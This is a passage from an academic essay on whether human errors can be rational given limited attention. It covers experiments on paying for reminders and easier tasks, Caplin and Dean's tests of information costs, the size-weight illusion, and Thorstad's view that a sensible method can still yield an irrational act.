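In one experiment, 2,306 people could earn a bonus for completing a survey that would open between two days and six weeks later. The researchers measured how much they would pay for three reminder emails. In another, 1,465 people judged whether an image of 100 equations contained more correct or more incorrect ones, where the split was 60 to 40. They could pay for an easier version, either with only 10 equations or with a split of 95 to 5. The table shows how much more people should have paid for each extra dollar of reward, and how much more they did pay:

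| Tool | Predicted increase | Observed increase |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders, bonus of $3 or $4 | $0.29 | $0.07 |
| Reminders, bonus of $11 or $12 | $0.16 | $0.02 |
| Fewer equations, first block | $0.19 | $0.10 |
| Fewer equations, second block | $0.19 | $0.03 |
| Clearer split, first block | $0.26 | −$0.01 |
| Clearer split, second block | $0.26 | $0.03 |

People paid too little attention to the reward in every case. Bronchetti and colleagues estimate that people underrated the effect of reminders by 84%. In a field experiment with 1,373 students and alumni on an online coding course, larger rewards for finishing lessons made participants more likely to use a planning tool, but by less than the theory predicts. That estimate was too imprecise to reject optimal behaviour.

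Experience didn't correct the mistake, and people valued the shorter task less accurately in the second block than in the first. The decline came mainly from people whose feedback showed that they had done at least as well on the long version as on the short one. This feedback was unreliable because each block had only three fixed tasks of each kind. Someone who is right 75% of the time on long tasks and 94% on short ones has about an even chance of doing at least as well on three long tasks as on three short ones.

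These results don't show that people misjudge how hard to look once they have started a task. People choosing a reminder have to predict their own future lapses, whereas people counting dots can notice whether they are still unsure. Some people may also name rough prices that hardly vary with the reward. Still, the argument that errors can be faultless holds only if people make good use of every option they have. If someone turns down a reminder that is worth more to them than its price and then forgets the survey, forgetting wasn't the best they could do.

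### Using what one has learned

An answer that is usually wrong can still be a good use of the evidence. Under Kornbrot's biased payoffs, D.P. pressed key 5 on 120 trials with tone 6 and on only 92 with tone 5. Pressing key 6 on those trials would have gained 11 points for each tone 6 but lost 19 for each tone 5, a net loss of 428 points. Given the payoffs, D.P. was right to prefer key 5 to key 6.

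The condition of "no improving action switches" tests whether people make good use of what they have learned, but it can't detect overconfidence when there are two answers with equal prizes. Someone who is 90% sure when they should be 70% sure still gives the better answer. But they stop looking too soon, which an experimenter who sees only the answers could mistake for a high cost of information.

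*Can resources save rationality?*, by Mandelbaum, Won and colleagues, raises a harder problem for resource-rational analysis. In "anti-Bayesian" effects, people update in the opposite direction from the one they should. The size–weight illusion seems to be one such effect. When two objects weigh the same, people expect the smaller one to be lighter, but it feels heavier when they lift it.

Perception can be biased away from expectations even when updating is correct. Wei and Stocker's model observer follows Bayes' rule exactly, yet its estimates are biased away from common stimuli because it encodes them more precisely than rare ones. Defending the size-weight illusion this way would require a separate task to measure how precisely people encode weights. Otherwise, the precision is just another quantity chosen to fit the error.

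### What no information cost can excuse

Critics can make the same complaint about the cost function. If a theorist may pick any cost after seeing the errors, the claim that people are optimal seems to rule nothing out. Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020) object in *The importance of constraints on constraints* that resource-rational analysis "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint", so that explanations of different abilities often have nothing in common. This Sims is Chris R. Sims, whose account faces a version of the same objection because every channel is optimal for some loss.

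For a single task, the complaint is largely correct. In Kornbrot's neutral condition, D.P. pressed every key more often for its own tone than for any other, so no switch of answers would have earned D.P. more. When that is true, some information cost makes the whole table of responses optimal, whatever the shape of the gradient.

Some behaviour across two or more tasks, such as accuracy that falls when the prize rises, cannot be explained by any information cost. Caplin and Dean give another example, which requires no knowledge of the person's tastes or prior beliefs. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and a person can bet on heads or tails for the same prize. They always bet on heads, without finding out how the coin landed. Then the experimenter adds the option of taking the prize for certain, and the person starts checking the coin and betting correctly every time.

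With the certain prize on offer, finding out gained them nothing, so its cost must have been zero. But then they should also have found out in the first task, where doing so would have won them the prize every time. The same reasoning applies to any cost function, because it compares the same two ways of learning in both tasks.

Caplin and Dean's conditions still leave the theorist a lot of freedom. They allow a different cost function for each prior, and they don't link the cost of reading one kind of stimulus to the cost of reading another. A claim that errors are optimal is more informative when one cost function has to cover several priors and kinds of stimuli.

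Bronchetti and colleagues' prediction is a useful test because it doesn't depend on the cost function, and people's behavior didn't match it. A defender could reply that working out the value of a reminder also takes effort, so people sensibly don't bother. This may be true, but it brings back the regress. Unless the defender can measure that effort, the same reply could be used to defend any price people might have offered.

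### Acting as if optimising and acting for reasons

Errors that pass every test of optimality may still not be rational. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, finds resource-rational analysis convincing as a method but not as a standard for judging people. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* similarly concludes that treating the brain as rational within its limits may be sound methodology, but that the case for redefining rational belief in this way is weak.

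The method only requires people to behave as if they were optimising. Jakob and Gershman's circuit behaves this way, but its neurons have no reasons for firing as they do, so it would be odd to praise their judgement. The same is true of much of perception. If D.P. mishears a tone despite listening as hard as possible, the error can't be justified or criticised, because D.P. didn't choose what to hear. But someone who stops counting balls because the prize is small has made a choice and can give a reason for it.

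Thorstad asks whether a sensible way of deciding makes the resulting act rational. The economist Herbert Simon thought so, and many theorists of bounded rationality agree. Thorstad thinks we should judge the act and the deliberation separately. One of his examples is a traveller who books the first hotel that meets a few requirements, including being within five miles of a conference. This saves effort and may be a sensible way to choose. But the traveller may reject an excellent, cheap hotel six miles away and then book a barely adequate one. In Thorstad's view, the booking is irrational even though the method isn't.

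A rationally inattentive agent is in a better position than this traveller, who saw the better hotel and turned it down. The agent gives the best answer for the evidence it has, so its errors come from ignorance, and both its decision to look briefly and its answer can be rational by Thorstad's standard.

That defence is weaker when the answer follows from something the person already knows. Thorstad discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, though the right answer is 5. They take longer and feel less sure than on versions without the trap, so they seem to sense that they might be wrong. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, and leaving this one unchecked may be a reasonable gamble, but Thorstad still calls the answer irrational.

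The red and blue balls fall between a hidden fact and this puzzle. Everything a person needs is on the screen, but they seem to lack the evidence until they have counted, because they can see a hundred balls without knowing how many are red. Anyone who has read the puzzle, by contrast, knows both facts that determine the price. Rational inattention therefore excuses failures to notice more easily than failures to reason. Lipman's model removes this distinction, since it treats a consequence that someone hasn't worked out as one more thing they don't know.

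Thorstad also appeals to blame. In one example, a mother with urgent worries about work and bills gives little thought to a loan and borrows too much, and her family loses its home. She may have put her attention where she needed it most, but Thorstad says that her family can blame her, and infers that taking the loan was irrational. The inference is doubtful, because if she had no better use for her attention, it is hard to say what she should have done differently. Her family's anger doesn't show that taking the loan was irrational.

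Experiments can help show whether people respond to reasons or merely have well-adapted habits. Grujic and colleagues' mice had enough sessions under each reward rule to adjust by trial and error. In Dewan and Neligh's dot task, the prize changed with every question, so people could not learn by repetition how much effort a prize of 73 points deserved. Many were still more accurate when the prize was larger, so they were responding to a reason, whether or not they gave it the right weight.
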